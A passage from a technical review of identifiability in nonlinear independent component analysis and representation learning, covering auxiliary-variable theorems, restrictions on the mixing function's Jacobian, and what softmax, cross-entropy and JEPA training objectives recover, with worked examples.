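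For a fixed network, R falls in proportion to 1/√N. Even with ν = 0, the whole bound then falls only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data (own calculation). If σ halves, the bound quadruples, and offsetting that takes 256 times as much data. Narrowly meeting the variability condition may therefore be of little practical use, although actual errors may be much smaller than this upper bound. If ν is nonzero, the bound also has a floor that more data cannot lower.

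The theorem bounds the second derivatives, which vanish for every linear mixture, including s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. Their vanishing therefore does not prove that the components are separated, contrary to what Lyu and Fu claim. Componentwise recovery also requires the products in step 4 to vanish. The theorem does not state a bound on these products, but a similar one probably follows from the proof, because the second derivatives are only some of the unknowns in its linear system.

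In their experiments, Lyu and Fu measured separation more directly, through the mutual information between each true component and its estimate. With two components and five time segments, separation improved as the network's layers widened from 4 to 64 units, then worsened at larger widths. In a second experiment, u was another nonlinear view of the same two components with added noise. Performance began to decline at a width of 128 with 5,000 samples and at 256 with 10,000. The bound predicts this trade-off, since a wider network has a smaller ν but a larger R. Lyu and Fu saw the same pattern when they used components learned from brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The true components of those recordings are unknown, so that test measures only how useful the features are.

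### Actions as the auxiliary variable

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, September 2026) extends this line of work to models that predict the consequences of actions. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes an observation and predicts the encoding of the next one, rather than every pixel. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero had shown earlier in 2026 that a JEPA can recover Gaussian latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. *I Act Therefore I Am* gives conditions for componentwise recovery.

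Their model has a hidden state with d components. Each component depends on some components of the previous state, on the action just taken, and on its own independent noise. The components can therefore influence one another over time, but they are conditionally independent given the previous state and the action. With the previous state fixed, the action plays the role of u. The theorem requires 2d + 1 actions that satisfy the same variability condition, and the proof again subtracts log-densities and differentiates. The theorem doesn't assume that the encoder is invertible, because Liu and colleagues derive local invertibility from the training objective.

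That objective rewards accurate prediction of the next encoding z and also rewards high entropy, which spreads the encodings out over a unit cube:

L = −E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ)

The theorem is stated for λ > 1, and its proof assumes that training reaches a theoretical lower bound on L. Reaching the bound with λ > 1 makes the encodings uniform over the cube, so their coordinates are independent at any one time. If each coordinate corresponds to one state component, the state components must also be independent at that time (own inference). A robot arm and the object it is pushing would normally violate this condition. With λ = 1, the state components no longer have to be independent, and the rest of the proof does not seem to need them to be.

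The simulations fit this reading. The practical loss weights prediction by α and an approximate entropy term by 1 − α, so λ is roughly (1 − α)/α. Recovery was poor for α below 0.50, where λ exceeds 1, and best near α = 0.51, where λ is about 0.96 (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the entropy term is approximate.

Liu and colleagues measured recovery by matching each learned coordinate with a true component and averaging the absolute rank correlations. For five components, the score rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires at least eleven actions, so recovery improves gradually with more variation rather than appearing suddenly at that threshold. The score was lower when actions changed only the means or only the variances, as the two-speaker example suggests.

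The method also recovered individual state components better than two other JEPA methods on four simulated control tasks with image observations. On one task, a nonlinear decoder could reconstruct the true state from a rival method's representation almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.989, yet the average correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.485. The representation contained nearly all the information about the state, but its coordinates did not correspond to the state's components.

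### Which assumptions the data can check

Liu and colleagues note that such assumptions are difficult to verify directly because nobody observes the process that generated the data. Still, some are easier to test than others.

A simple way to check whether u has any effect on the recordings is to train a flexible classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones. If it cannot, u is probably useless. We can also compare the number of distinct values of u with 2n + 1, although this requires deciding on n, the number of components.

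Data can provide evidence against conditional independence but can't confirm it. Without u, the Darmois construction always produces independent outputs, so no dataset could contradict the model. With many values of u, a single encoder has to produce independent outputs for all of them, and usually no such encoder exists if the assumption is false (own inference). Outputs that remain dependent within a single value of u therefore suggest that the assumption is false, though poor training can also cause this dependence.

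We can check sufficient variability on a trained model's densities instead of the true densities qᵢ, because the proof also works with the two models swapped. Suppose a trained model fits the data, its outputs are conditionally independent, and its own log-densities satisfy the variability condition. Any other invertible model with conditionally independent components that fits equally well must then agree with it up to order and componentwise distortion. If the true process is such a model, the learned components match the true ones (own inference). To run the check, we estimate the difference vectors from the trained model and test whether they are nearly linearly dependent. In the example where only the means change, the rotated outputs fail this check, as do the true voices. Second derivatives of estimated densities are noisy, so a narrow pass would not be convincing.

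The invertibility of the mixing function is the hardest assumption to test. We can examine an encoder's invertibility by trying to reconstruct x from its outputs, but if two different states produce the same observation, the observations contain no information about the difference. In a simulation, where the true state is known and the loss can be measured, Liu and colleagues' recovery score fell from 0.958 to 0.531 as they removed observed coordinates.

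## Recovery from restrictions on the mixing function

A folder of unlabelled photographs has no time order, class labels or recorded actions to serve as an auxiliary variable. We may still be able to recover the components of such data if we restrict the mixing function. Most proposed restrictions are conditions on the function's Jacobian, each column of which describes how one component affects the observations.

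Suppose two mixing functions explain the same observations equally well, f with components s and f̂ with components y. By the chain rule, their Jacobians satisfy

J_f̂(y) = J_f(s) T

where T is the Jacobian of the map from y to s. Componentwise recovery means that T has exactly one nonzero entry in each row. If J_f and J_f̂ must both meet some condition, T can no longer be arbitrary, and the hope is that independence then rules out whatever mixing remains.

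Some natural conditions restrict T too little. A volume-preserving mixing function has det J_f = 1 everywhere, which is a single equation at each point however many entries the matrix has. The twisted Gaussian satisfies it. For any component density that is twice differentiable with a bounded gradient, Buchholz and colleagues construct a continuous family of volume-preserving mixing functions that all produce the same data, so knowing the density in advance isn't enough to identify the mixing function. They compare these maps to a fluid, which we can stir without changing its volume, and contrast them with a solid, which we can only turn and shift.

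### Conformal maps

A conformal map preserves angles. Near each point it rotates or reflects its input and scales it by the same factor in every direction:

J_f(s) = λ(s) O(s)

Here λ(s) is a nonzero number and O(s) is an orthogonal matrix, meaning its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. An example is f(s) = (s₁² − s₂², 2s₁s₂), restricted to s₁ > 0 so that it is invertible. At s = (2, 1), the columns of its Jacobian are (4, 2) and (−2, 4), which are perpendicular and both about 4.47 long (own calculation).

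For three or more components, Buchholz and colleagues prove recovery up to order, sign, a shift and one scale factor common to all the components. At most one component may be Gaussian, and the densities must not be pathological. The proof rests on a nineteenth-century theorem of Liouville, which gives every conformal map in three or more dimensions explicitly:

h(y) = b + αA(y − a)/|y − a|^ε, with ε = 0 or 2

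Here A is an orthogonal matrix, a and b are constant vectors, and α is a scalar. The map between two conformal models is conformal, so it must have this form. If ε = 0, the map is a scaled rotation or reflection plus a shift, and by the theorem for linear ICA, the only remaining ambiguities are order and sign. If ε = 2, the map includes an inversion, which swaps points near a with points far away.

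Independence rules out inversions, which is easiest to see when the components are bounded (own calculation). If independent components each fill an interval, together they fill a box. An inversion bends each face of the box into part of a sphere unless the plane of that face passes through the inversion's centre a. At most one face of each parallel pair can lie in such a plane, so at least half of the faces bend. The result is not a box, so the outputs cannot be independent.

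There are far more conformal maps in two dimensions than in higher dimensions, including most of the functions studied in complex analysis. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if the mapping of one point is known, the components can be recovered up to a rotation. Buchholz and colleagues later removed both the need for a known point and the rotation ambiguity, for components that fill bounded intervals with densities bounded above and away from zero.

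Liouville's theorem also limits the mixtures that conformal maps can describe. With three or more components and equally many observations, the conformal family has few parameters and is barely more flexible than a linear mixture. It is much more flexible when there are more observations than components. Buchholz and colleagues also enlarge the family by allowing a separate distortion of each component before the conformal map, which adds to the ambiguity in the recovered components.

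### Orthogonal columns

Gresele and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, which they call independent mechanism analysis. The columns of the Jacobian must be perpendicular but may differ in length:

J_fᵀ J_f is diagonal

The idea comes from research on causality, where researchers commonly assume that the mechanisms through which different causes act are not tuned to one another. Polar coordinates satisfy the condition. If the components are a radius r and an angle θ, then x = (r cos θ, r sin θ), and at r = 2 and θ = 30° the Jacobian has rows (0.87, −1) and (0.50, 1.73). Its columns are perpendicular, as the condition requires, but their lengths are 1 and 2, so the map isn't conformal. Distorting a component only changes the length of its column, so the condition can guarantee componentwise recovery at best.

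The condition is also easy to turn into a training penalty. The absolute determinant of a matrix is at most the product of its column lengths, and the two are equal exactly when the columns are perpendicular. The penalty is therefore

Σᵢ log |∂f/∂sᵢ| − log |det J_f|

which is zero for perpendicular columns and positive otherwise.

Requiring the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be perpendicular excludes the Darmois construction, except in the harmless case where the recordings are already independent. The mixing function that a Darmois encoder implies has a Jacobian with zeros above the diagonal, so the only nonzero entry in its last column is at the bottom. Every other column must have a zero at the bottom to be perpendicular to it. Repeating the argument for the remaining columns shows that the whole matrix is diagonal (own calculation). Each recording then depends on only one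 output, so the recordings must have been independent to begin with.

The Jacobian of the earlier mixture of two voices into a sum and a difference has perpendicular columns, (1, 1) and (1, −1). At s = (0.2, 0.6), the Jacobian of the Darmois alternative has columns (1.25, −0.63) and (0, 1.60), whose dot product is −1 instead of 0. The mixing function implied by the twisted Gaussian also has Jacobian columns that are not perpendicular, with a dot product of about 1.23 at s = (1, 0).

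The condition depends on the units of measurement, which is a weakness. Doubling the gain of microphone one changes the columns of the sum-and-difference mixture to (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3 rather than 0 (own calculation). The mixing function then no longer meets the condition, although the room and the voices are unchanged. Whether a map is conformal also depends on the units.

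Some spurious solutions also survive. Suppose two recordings are independent standard normals. Each microphone may record one voice, or the components may be the radius and angle of the point (x₁, x₂), which are also independent and produce the recordings through polar coordinates. The Jacobian of the mixing function has perpendicular columns in both cases. Excluding Gaussian components does not remove this ambiguity, because we can transform each Gaussian voice into a uniform one and the columns stay perpendicular. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that, in general, we must exclude distributions of the observations rather than of the components. They also extend the polar construction to every smooth distribution of observations that is unchanged by rotation.

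They regard these cases as exceptional and conjecture that typical mixing functions with orthogonal columns are identifiable, but they prove only a local result. Suppose the components are uniform on a cube, and a mixing function with orthogonal columns changes gradually over time. Suppose also that we know the function everywhere at the start, and near the boundary of the cube at all later times. If the changes are analytic in time, meaning that a power series describes them around each moment, then the distribution of the observations determines the function everywhere at every later time. Such deformations of a correct model's interior must therefore change the data distribution or break the orthogonality of the columns. With unrestricted mixing, a gradual deformation can preserve the data distribution, as the rotation inside a disc showed. The theorem leaves open whether there are isolated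 spurious solutions that no gradual deformation can reach.

A further theorem drops the need to know the boundary for one family of maps, in which f stretches each component by a random factor and then rotates the result. With probability 1 over the stretching factors, no gradual deformation of such a map preserves both the data and the right angles.

### Does orthogonality suffice for full recovery?

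Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, claim that the components can be recovered up to order and componentwise distortion, and present this as a challenge to the impossibility results for unsupervised learning. They give one theorem for independent components and another for dependent ones, and both assume more than orthogonal Jacobian columns.

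| | Local theorem (Buchholz and colleagues) | Independent components (Simon and colleagues) | Dependent components (Simon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing function | Orthogonal columns, changing analytically over time | Orthogonal columns, real-analytic | Orthogonal columns, real-analytic |
| Components | Uniform on a cube | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Bounded, with every combination of values possible |
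| Boundary | f known near the boundary | f well behaved up to and on the boundary | The same, which the bounded range is meant to ensure |
| Alternatives excluded by assumption | Those that gradual deformation cannot reach | Those that break the "relative frame" condition | Those that break the "relative frame" condition |

A real-analytic function equals its own power series around every point, so its behaviour in any small region fixes it everywhere. The "relative frame" condition is easiest to explain through the proof:

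1. If two models have orthogonal columns, the matrix T that connects them is a diagonal matrix times an orthogonal matrix R times another diagonal matrix. Simon and colleagues call R the relative frame. Componentwise recovery requires R to be a reordering with possible sign changes.
2. Rescale each component so that both sets of components fill a cube. Because both mixing functions are well behaved on the boundary, the map between the cubes sends faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
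3. Along each edge, R must therefore be a constant reordering with signs.
4. At a corner, then, R doesn't change when we vary any one component. Simon and colleagues assume that in such a case R doesn't change when several components vary together either.
5. R is therefore constant near the corner and, being real-analytic, constant everywhere.

Step 4 doesn't follow from orthogonality. For example, if u₁ and u₂ are distances from a corner along two edges, the rotation angle u₁u₂ is zero along both edges but not between them (own calculation). Orthogonality may forbid relative frames of this kind, but the proof excludes them by assumption. Simon and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an effect belonging to several factors jointly, but to none individually, would contradict the idea of independent mechanisms.

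The assumption also applies to pairs of models. If the true mixing function and a rival together violate it, one of them must be excluded from the model class, but excluding the true function would satisfy the assumption as well as excluding the rival would (own inference).

The boundary condition excludes the polar explanation of Gaussian recordings, because every angle gives the same point at radius zero. It also forces the observations to be bounded, since a continuous function on a closed cube can't take arbitrarily large values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a rotation that mixes unbounded voices, such as those with a Laplace distribution, although linear ICA recovers them (own inference). Simon and colleagues do allow unbounded components if the mixing function compresses them into a bounded range.

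The limit on the number of Gaussian components is stranger. A Gaussian component and its distortion into a uniform one describe the same process, and the model class allows either, so the limit excludes one description but keeps an equivalent one. Gaussian observations, which cause the problem Buchholz and colleagues identified, are already excluded because they are unbounded.

In an August 2026 survey, Forré counts the exclusion of Darmois solutions as established but writes that orthogonal columns alone are not known to give full identifiability. He cites Gresele and colleagues for this and does not discuss the newer claim. The two positions are compatible because the new theorems add assumptions. Buchholz and colleagues left open whether orthogonality and independence suffice for typical mixing functions, and this still seems to be unresolved.

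Simon and colleagues got encouraging results from 720 models trained on simulated data with three, six or nine components. Half of the models were trained with the orthogonality penalty. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the components, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. Results were similar for independent and dependent components. However, the Jacobians of the simulated mixing functions all had orthogonal columns, so the experiments don't show what happens when the columns aren't orthogonal. They also can't rule out spurious solutions that training happened not to find.

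### Sparse Jacobians

If each microphone picks up only some of the voices, the zeros in the Jacobian may be enough to tell the voices apart. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* makes this precise. Let Fᵢ be the set of components that affect observation i anywhere in their range. Structural sparsity requires that, for every component k, there is a set Cₖ of observations that have only that component in common:

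⋂ Fᵢ over i in Cₖ = {k}

The following pattern for three voices and three microphones satisfies it, with a star for each entry that can be nonzero:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | * | * | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | * | * |
| x₃ | * | 0 | * |

Microphones one and three have only voice one in common, and other pairs isolate the other two voices in the same way. With two voices and two microphones, the condition holds only if each microphone picks up a single voice (own calculation).

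The learner looks for the fit with the fewest nonzero entries. Intuitively, mixing the components fills in zeros. For example, if every star in the table is 1, rotating the first two components by 45 degrees raises the number of nonzero entries from six to seven (own calculation). The theorem guarantees componentwise recovery for a smooth, invertible mixing function with as many observations as components.

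A technical assumption carries much of the proof. Roughly, the nonzero entries in each row of J_f must vary enough from point to point, and a fixed matrix with the same zeros as T must be able to stand in for T at several points. The argument then runs as follows (own reconstruction):

1. If component j affects observation i, row j of T can be nonzero only for estimated components that also affect observation i.
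2. Since T is invertible, we can number the estimated components so that its diagonal entries are nonzero. Every star in the true pattern then also appears in the estimated one.
3. The estimated pattern has no more stars than the true one, so the two patterns are identical.
4. Row j of T can therefore be nonzero only for components that belong to every set Fᵢ containing j. Under structural sparsity, that is j alone.

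The paper describes the technical assumption as almost always satisfied, but in the three-voice example it fails for the Darmois construction, a rival solution that always exists (own calculation). This construction makes x₁ depend on one output, x₂ on two and x₃ on three. It therefore has six nonzero entries, as many as the true pattern, so counting entries cannot exclude it. A learner could still reject it by checking structural sparsity on the fitted pattern, because the construction's second output never appears without the first. Larger sparse systems are safer. If four voices reach four microphones in the same circular arrangement, the true pattern has eight nonzero entries and a Darmois solution has at least nine.

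Structural sparsity depends on the choice of observations, because adding two recordings together usually removes zeros from the Jacobian. Changing a microphone's gain has no effect, since rescaling an observation leaves the zeros in place. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* also applies the idea to linear mixtures of Gaussian components, which methods based on non-Gaussianity can't separate, and recovers them up to order and scale under a similar technical assumption. Zheng and Zhang continued this work in *Generalizing nonlinear ICA beyond structural sparsity* (2023).

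An intersection is informative even when it contains more than one component. Suppose voices one and two reach exactly the same microphones. No choice of microphones isolates either voice, so the smallest intersection containing voice one is {1, 2}. By step 4, voices one and two depend only on outputs one and two (own inference, under the same technical assumption). Each of these outputs may mix the two voices, but together they determine both and contain nothing else. A claim about the pair can therefore be reliable even when a claim about either voice alone is not. Independent subspace analysis provides a similar kind of recovery in the linear case. Forré explains that if groups of components are independent of one another but dependent within each group, linear ICA recovers each group up to an invertible transformation within it.

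### Diverse influence

Nguyen and Fu's *Diverse influence component analysis* (2025) assumes that each component controls a sufficiently distinct aspect of the observations. It doesn't require the Jacobian to have zeros or orthogonal columns. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) describe the formal condition as a "sufficiently scattered" Jacobian and note that it needs many more observations than components. Among the models that fit, the learner chooses the one whose Jacobian has the largest volume.

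A linear example shows how volume can select the right components (own calculation). Take two components and five observations, with a Jacobian whose rows are

(0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, −0.2), (0.2, −0.8), (0.5, 0.5)

Volume here means √det(JᵀJ), the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. We could increase it indefinitely by enlarging the columns, so we require the absolute values in each row to add up to at most 1. In all five rows they add up to exactly 1, so the rows, plotted as points in the plane, lie on the boundary of the diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

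Now suppose a rival solution mixes the components through a 45-degree rotation. The first row becomes about (0.71, −0.42), whose absolute values sum to 1.13. Every entry must then shrink by 12% to bring the row back inside the diamond, which reduces the volume by 22%.

The same holds for every other mixture. The rows and their negatives are spread widely enough to surround the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond, a circle of radius 0.71. Any T that keeps the rows inside the diamond must also keep this circle inside it, so T cannot increase the area. If T preserves the area, it maps the circle to itself and must be a rotation or reflection. The first four rows touch the diamond on both sides of each corner, so only quarter turns and reflections that map the diamond to itself keep them inside. These maps only reorder the components or change their signs. If the rows had clustered around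 one direction, some T could have stretched them apart and increased the area while keeping them inside the diamond.

The columns in this example have a dot product of 0.25 and contain no zeros, so neither of the previous two conditions would apply. But the limit on the rows depends on the units of each observation, as the requirement of orthogonal columns did. Manring and Huang also point out that this method, like structural sparsity and orthogonal columns, needs training penalties that take a lot of computation because they are computed from the Jacobian.

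### Smooth mixing and densities with kinks

Manring and Huang avoid those penalties by restricting the mixing function only through its smoothness. They assume that f and its inverse are real-analytic, and that all components share a known density with a kink, which is a point where the slope of the log-density jumps:

α′(β−) ≠ α′(β+)

Here α is the log-density and β is the location of the kink. The main example is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|s|) at unit scale, so the slope of α jumps from 1 to −1 at zero. The Jacobian at any single point can be any invertible matrix. The bent mixture from the first section, for example, qualifies because it and its inverse are polynomials (own calculation). Order, sign and possibly a shift remain undetermined.

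For two Laplace voices, the reason fits in a few lines. Let h be the map from the true components to the estimated ones. Both have the same density, so the formula for changing variables gives

log |det J_h(s)| = |h₁(s)| + |h₂(s)| − |s₁| − |s₂|

The left side is real-analytic, so the right side can't have kinks. The terms |s₁| and |s₂| have kinks along the two axes, and only the kinks of |h₁| and |h₂| can cancel them. Each axis must therefore be the zero line of one output. A 45-degree rotation fails because the kinks of |h₁| and |h₂| then lie along the diagonals.

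Suppose that, after reordering the outputs and adjusting their signs, h₁ has the same sign as s₁ and h₂ the same sign as s₂. Where both voices are positive, the right side is h₁ + h₂ − s₁ − s₂. Where only s₁ is negative, it is −h₁ + h₂ + s₁ − s₂. Each expression is real-analytic and equals the left side on a whole region, so the two expressions must agree everywhere. Setting them equal gives h₁ = s₁, and the same argument gives h₂ = s₂ (own derivation).

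The rotated-Gaussian construction doesn't contradict this result, because the function that converts a Laplace variable into a Gaussian one has a kink in its derivative and so isn't real-analytic.

Real-analytic functions can nevertheless approximate any smooth function as closely as we like on a closed, bounded region, and that includes spurious solutions. Manring and Huang acknowledge that recovery may therefore fail in practice for bounded components. Their simulations with 25 components bear this out. They scored recovery by matched correlations, much as Liu and colleagues did, on two kinds of nonlinear mixture:

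| Component density | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.953 | 0.916 |
| Laplace cut off at ±2 | 0.400 | 0.394 |
| Triangular | 0.385 | 0.395 |
| Gaussian | 0.417 | 0.423 |

The theorem covers the cut-off Laplace and the triangular density, but recovery is about as poor for both as for the Gaussian, which it doesn't cover. Manring and Huang argue that the approximation problem doesn't arise for the full Laplace distribution because it is unbounded. This is not fully convincing, since any finite sample lies in a bounded region, where the same approximations are available (own inference). The cut removes only the outermost 14% of the distribution, so the good result for the full Laplace may depend largely on its tails or on how training behaves. The models for the cut-off density also had an extra layer to keep their outputs in range, which makes the comparison less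 direct.

Another experiment tested different activation functions in the network, with five and ten components. Networks with real-analytic activations scored between 0.765 and 0.945, and the others scored between 0.067 and 0.577. The lowest scores suggest that training failed, which is a different problem from finding a spurious solution.

Manring and Huang also trained ten models on the daily returns of 15 stocks, where the true components are unknown. The average correlation between matched components of different models was 0.871 with a Laplace density and 0.516 with a Gaussian density. This is evidence that the Laplace models agree with one another, but it does not show that they found real causes of stock returns.

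The kinks can instead be in the mixing function, while the components have smooth densities. Manring and Huang note that Kivva and colleagues proved in 2022 that components following mixtures of Gaussians can be recovered up to order, scale and shift if the mixing function is piecewise affine.

### How far the conditions can be tested

We can't inspect the true mixing function, but we can test whether any model that meets a given condition fits the data. The test is informative only if most datasets would fail it, which we can judge roughly by counting equations (own calculation). With n components and n observations, the mixing function consists of n unknown functions. Requiring the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal imposes n(n − 1)/2 equations at each point, and matching the data distribution adds one more. With two components, there are two equations for two unknown functions, so nearly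 any dataset may have a solution, at least locally. With three components, there are four equations for three unknown functions, so a good fit starts to be evidence for orthogonality. Requiring the mixing function to be conformal imposes n(n + 1)/2 − 1 equations, so that condition is easier to refute.

| Condition on the mixing function | Freedom left | Can the condition be tested? |
|---|---|---|
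| Volume-preserving | Mixtures of the components | Testing would not help, since recovery fails even if it holds |
| Conformal | Order, sign, shift and one common scale | Partly: most data have no conformal fit |
| Orthogonal columns alone | Unknown; only some gradual deformations are excluded | Partly with three or more components, hardly with two |
| Orthogonal columns with the added assumptions of Simon and colleagues | Order and componentwise distortion | Not fully: the relative-frame condition concerns pairs of models |
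| Structural sparsity | Order and componentwise distortion | Partly: we can check the fitted pattern, but not whether a sparser fit exists |
| Sparse pattern in which some components always appear together | Order, plus any invertible mixing within such a group | Partly, in the same way |
| Diverse influence | Order and sign in the linear example | Partly: we can check how widely the rows of the fitted Jacobian spread |
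| Real-analytic, with a known kinked density | Order, sign and shift | Hardly: analytic functions can closely imitate functions that are not analytic |

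## What standard training objectives recover

The methods described so far were designed to recover components. Most of the networks that researchers interpret were trained for other objectives, such as classifying images, distinguishing matching from mismatched pairs of observations, or predicting the next word. For many of these networks, the objective still determines the last hidden layer up to a linear map. Connecting that layer to the true components requires further assumptions about the data.

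### Why equal probabilities imply a linear map

A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a hidden vector h(x), and each label k has its own output vector wₖ. The label's score is the dot product wₖ · h(x). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

p(k | x) = exp(wₖ · h(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h(x))

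Most language models have the same form. The input is the preceding text, the labels are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. Roeder and colleagues show that several contrastive methods also fit this form.

Suppose that models a and b give every label the same probability for every input, and that their hidden vectors have two entries. Three labels are enough to relate the two models:

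1. Take label 0 as the reference and divide p(1 | x) by p(0 | x). The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves (w₁ − w₀) · h(x).
2. Do the same for label 2, which gives (w₂ − w₀) · h(x).
3. Put the two differences w₁ − w₀ and w₂ − w₀ into the rows of a matrix D. Then D h(x) is the pair of log-ratios.
4. The models have the same probabilities and therefore the same log-ratios, so D_a h_a(x) = D_b h_b(x).
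5. If D_b is invertible, h_b(x) = D_b⁻¹ D_a h_a(x). This matrix contains only output vectors, so it is the same for every input. If D_a is invertible too, so is the whole matrix.

For example (own calculation), suppose the probabilities of labels 0, 1 and 2 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the log-ratios of labels 1 and 2 to label 0 are 0.92 and 0.41. If model a has output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), its hidden vector must be (0.92, 0.41). If model b has output vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), its hidden vector must be (0.66, 0.26). For every input, the entries of b's hidden vector are half the sum and half the difference of the entries of a's.

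A hidden vector with M entries requires M linearly independent differences between output vectors, and therefore at least M + 1 labels. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. They consider it mild because randomly initialised output vectors satisfy it with probability one. Language models usually have enough labels, since each token is a label and there are far more tokens than hidden entries.

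*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that multiplying the hidden vector by any invertible matrix G, and the unembedding matrix by G⁻¹, leaves every token's probability unchanged. The probabilities therefore determine the hidden vector up to an invertible linear map that the model class can represent, and no further (own inference). Such a map also changes the derivatives of the hidden vector.

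If the diversity condition fails, the training objective constrains the hidden vector much less. With only two labels and a two-dimensional hidden vector, the objective fixes a single log-ratio, so the vector's component perpendicular to w₁ − w₀ can be any function of the input. Hong gives a similar example for language models, in which next-token predictions are optimal even though part of the hidden state varies randomly in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output.

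### When cross-entropy recovers true components

The argument above shows only that models agree with each other. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls this statistical identifiability and reserves the term structural identifiability for a match with the unobserved variables behind the data.

To get from agreement to recovery, the log-ratios themselves must be linear in the true components. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* assumes a data model with this property. Each observation comes from a latent point s on the unit sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c, also on the sphere, and the points of that class scatter evenly around the centre:

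p(s | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · s)

The constant κ sets how tightly the points cluster. It is the same for every class, so for equally common classes the true log-ratio between class c and class 0 is κ(v_c − v₀) · s. A network that has learned the true probabilities must satisfy

(w_c − w₀) · h(x) = κ(v_c − v₀) · s

Steps 3 to 5 then apply with the true process in place of model a, so h(x) is a linear function of s (this is my own derivation, which is shorter than the published proof). This requires that the class centres be numerous and spread out enough, and that different latent points produce different observations.

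The paper's first theorem concerns a task without human labels, in which each training image is its own class and the network must recognise altered copies of it. Minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct label, then recovers the latent points up to a linear map. If the output vectors must also have length 1, only a rotation or reflection and a common scale remain unknown. Images from the same underlying class end up with identical output vectors, even though training does not use these class labels. Ordinary supervised classification is a special case in which many images share a label. The paper also reports that training on simple classification tasks recovered latent factors up to linear maps on a standard set of disentanglement benchmarks, and that a linear map can decode proxies for such factors from the outputs of networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

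The result depends heavily on the shape of the clusters. If two Gaussian classes had the same centre but different spreads, the log-ratio would depend on s² instead of s, so training would not require the network to represent the sign of s, as with time-contrastive learning (own inference).

The spherical model also makes it harder to remove the leftover linear map. The coordinates of a point on the unit sphere can't be independent because their squares add up to 1, so linear ICA's guarantee doesn't apply to them (own inference).

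### Joint-embedding prediction in a Gaussian world

The joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) described earlier have no softmax layer, so they need a different proof. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) studies a version called LeJEPA. One term in its training loss pulls the encodings y and y′ of two related observations together. A second term pushes the distribution of encodings towards independent standard normals so that they can't all collapse to one point.

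Their theorem assumes that the n true components are independent standard normals and change from one observation to the next according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the encodings have exactly the target distribution, then

E|y′ − y|² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)n

with equality only when y = Qs for an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection.

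In the proof, each output has variance 1, so bringing y and y′ closer together is the same as increasing each output's correlation with its next value. Because the true components are Gaussian, any output is a sum of uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts in those components. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ with its next value, so any nonlinearity lowers the output's correlation. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.90 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part.

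The twisted Gaussian shows this effect. Its outputs are independent standard normals, so the second training term can't detect the twist. But with ρ = 0.9, each twisted output correlates with its next value at only about 0.42, compared with 0.90 for a true component (own calculation). Klindt and colleagues included a similar twist in their test mixtures to make the same point.

They also prove a converse for any world with independent components, a stationary distribution and additive noise. If every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, the components must be Gaussian. Linear ICA could remove the remaining rotation if the components were non-Gaussian, but linearity is guaranteed only when they are Gaussian.

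The theorem also assumes that all components change at the same rate, since it uses a single ρ. Suppose one component has ρ = 0.95 and another 0.80. The square of the slow component, suitably centred and scaled, has a correlation of 0.95² = 0.90 with its next value, higher than the fast component's 0.80. An encoder that only had to produce uncorrelated outputs of variance 1 would therefore do better by outputting the slow component twice, once directly and once squared, and dropping the fast one (own calculation). The full Gaussian requirement excludes this particular solution, but the published proof doesn't cover unequal rates.

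In simulations with up to 1,024 components, LeJEPA recovered the components with a linear-fit R² above 0.999. The encoder had the same architecture as the mixing function, so the simulations tested whether training reaches the optimum rather than whether an arbitrary encoder could represent it.

### From a rotation to individual components

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, published in October, remove the remaining rotation by looking at how the observations depend on the components. Rotating Gaussian components leaves their distribution unchanged, but it usually changes which observations each component affects. The method needs three assumptions:

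- An earlier stage, such as LeJEPA, has recovered the components up to a linear map. Standardising the encodings then leaves only a rotation or reflection.
- No two components affect exactly the same set of observations. Zheng and colleagues call this structural diversity.
- The effects of the components on any one observation do not cancel in a fixed combination.

Suppose microphone one picks up both voices and microphone two picks up only voice two. The Jacobian of the mixing function then has three nonzero entries. After the voices are rotated by 45 degrees, both rotated components affect both microphones, so the Jacobian has four. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the rotation whose Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries recovers every component up to order and sign.

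Structural diversity is a weaker condition than the previous section's structural sparsity. This example violates structural sparsity because no choice of microphones isolates voice one. Structural diversity can be weaker because the linear stage has already narrowed the possible solutions. As with the three voices earlier, counting entries alone can't exclude a Darmois solution, but the linear stage excludes any that isn't a linear function of the true components (own inference).

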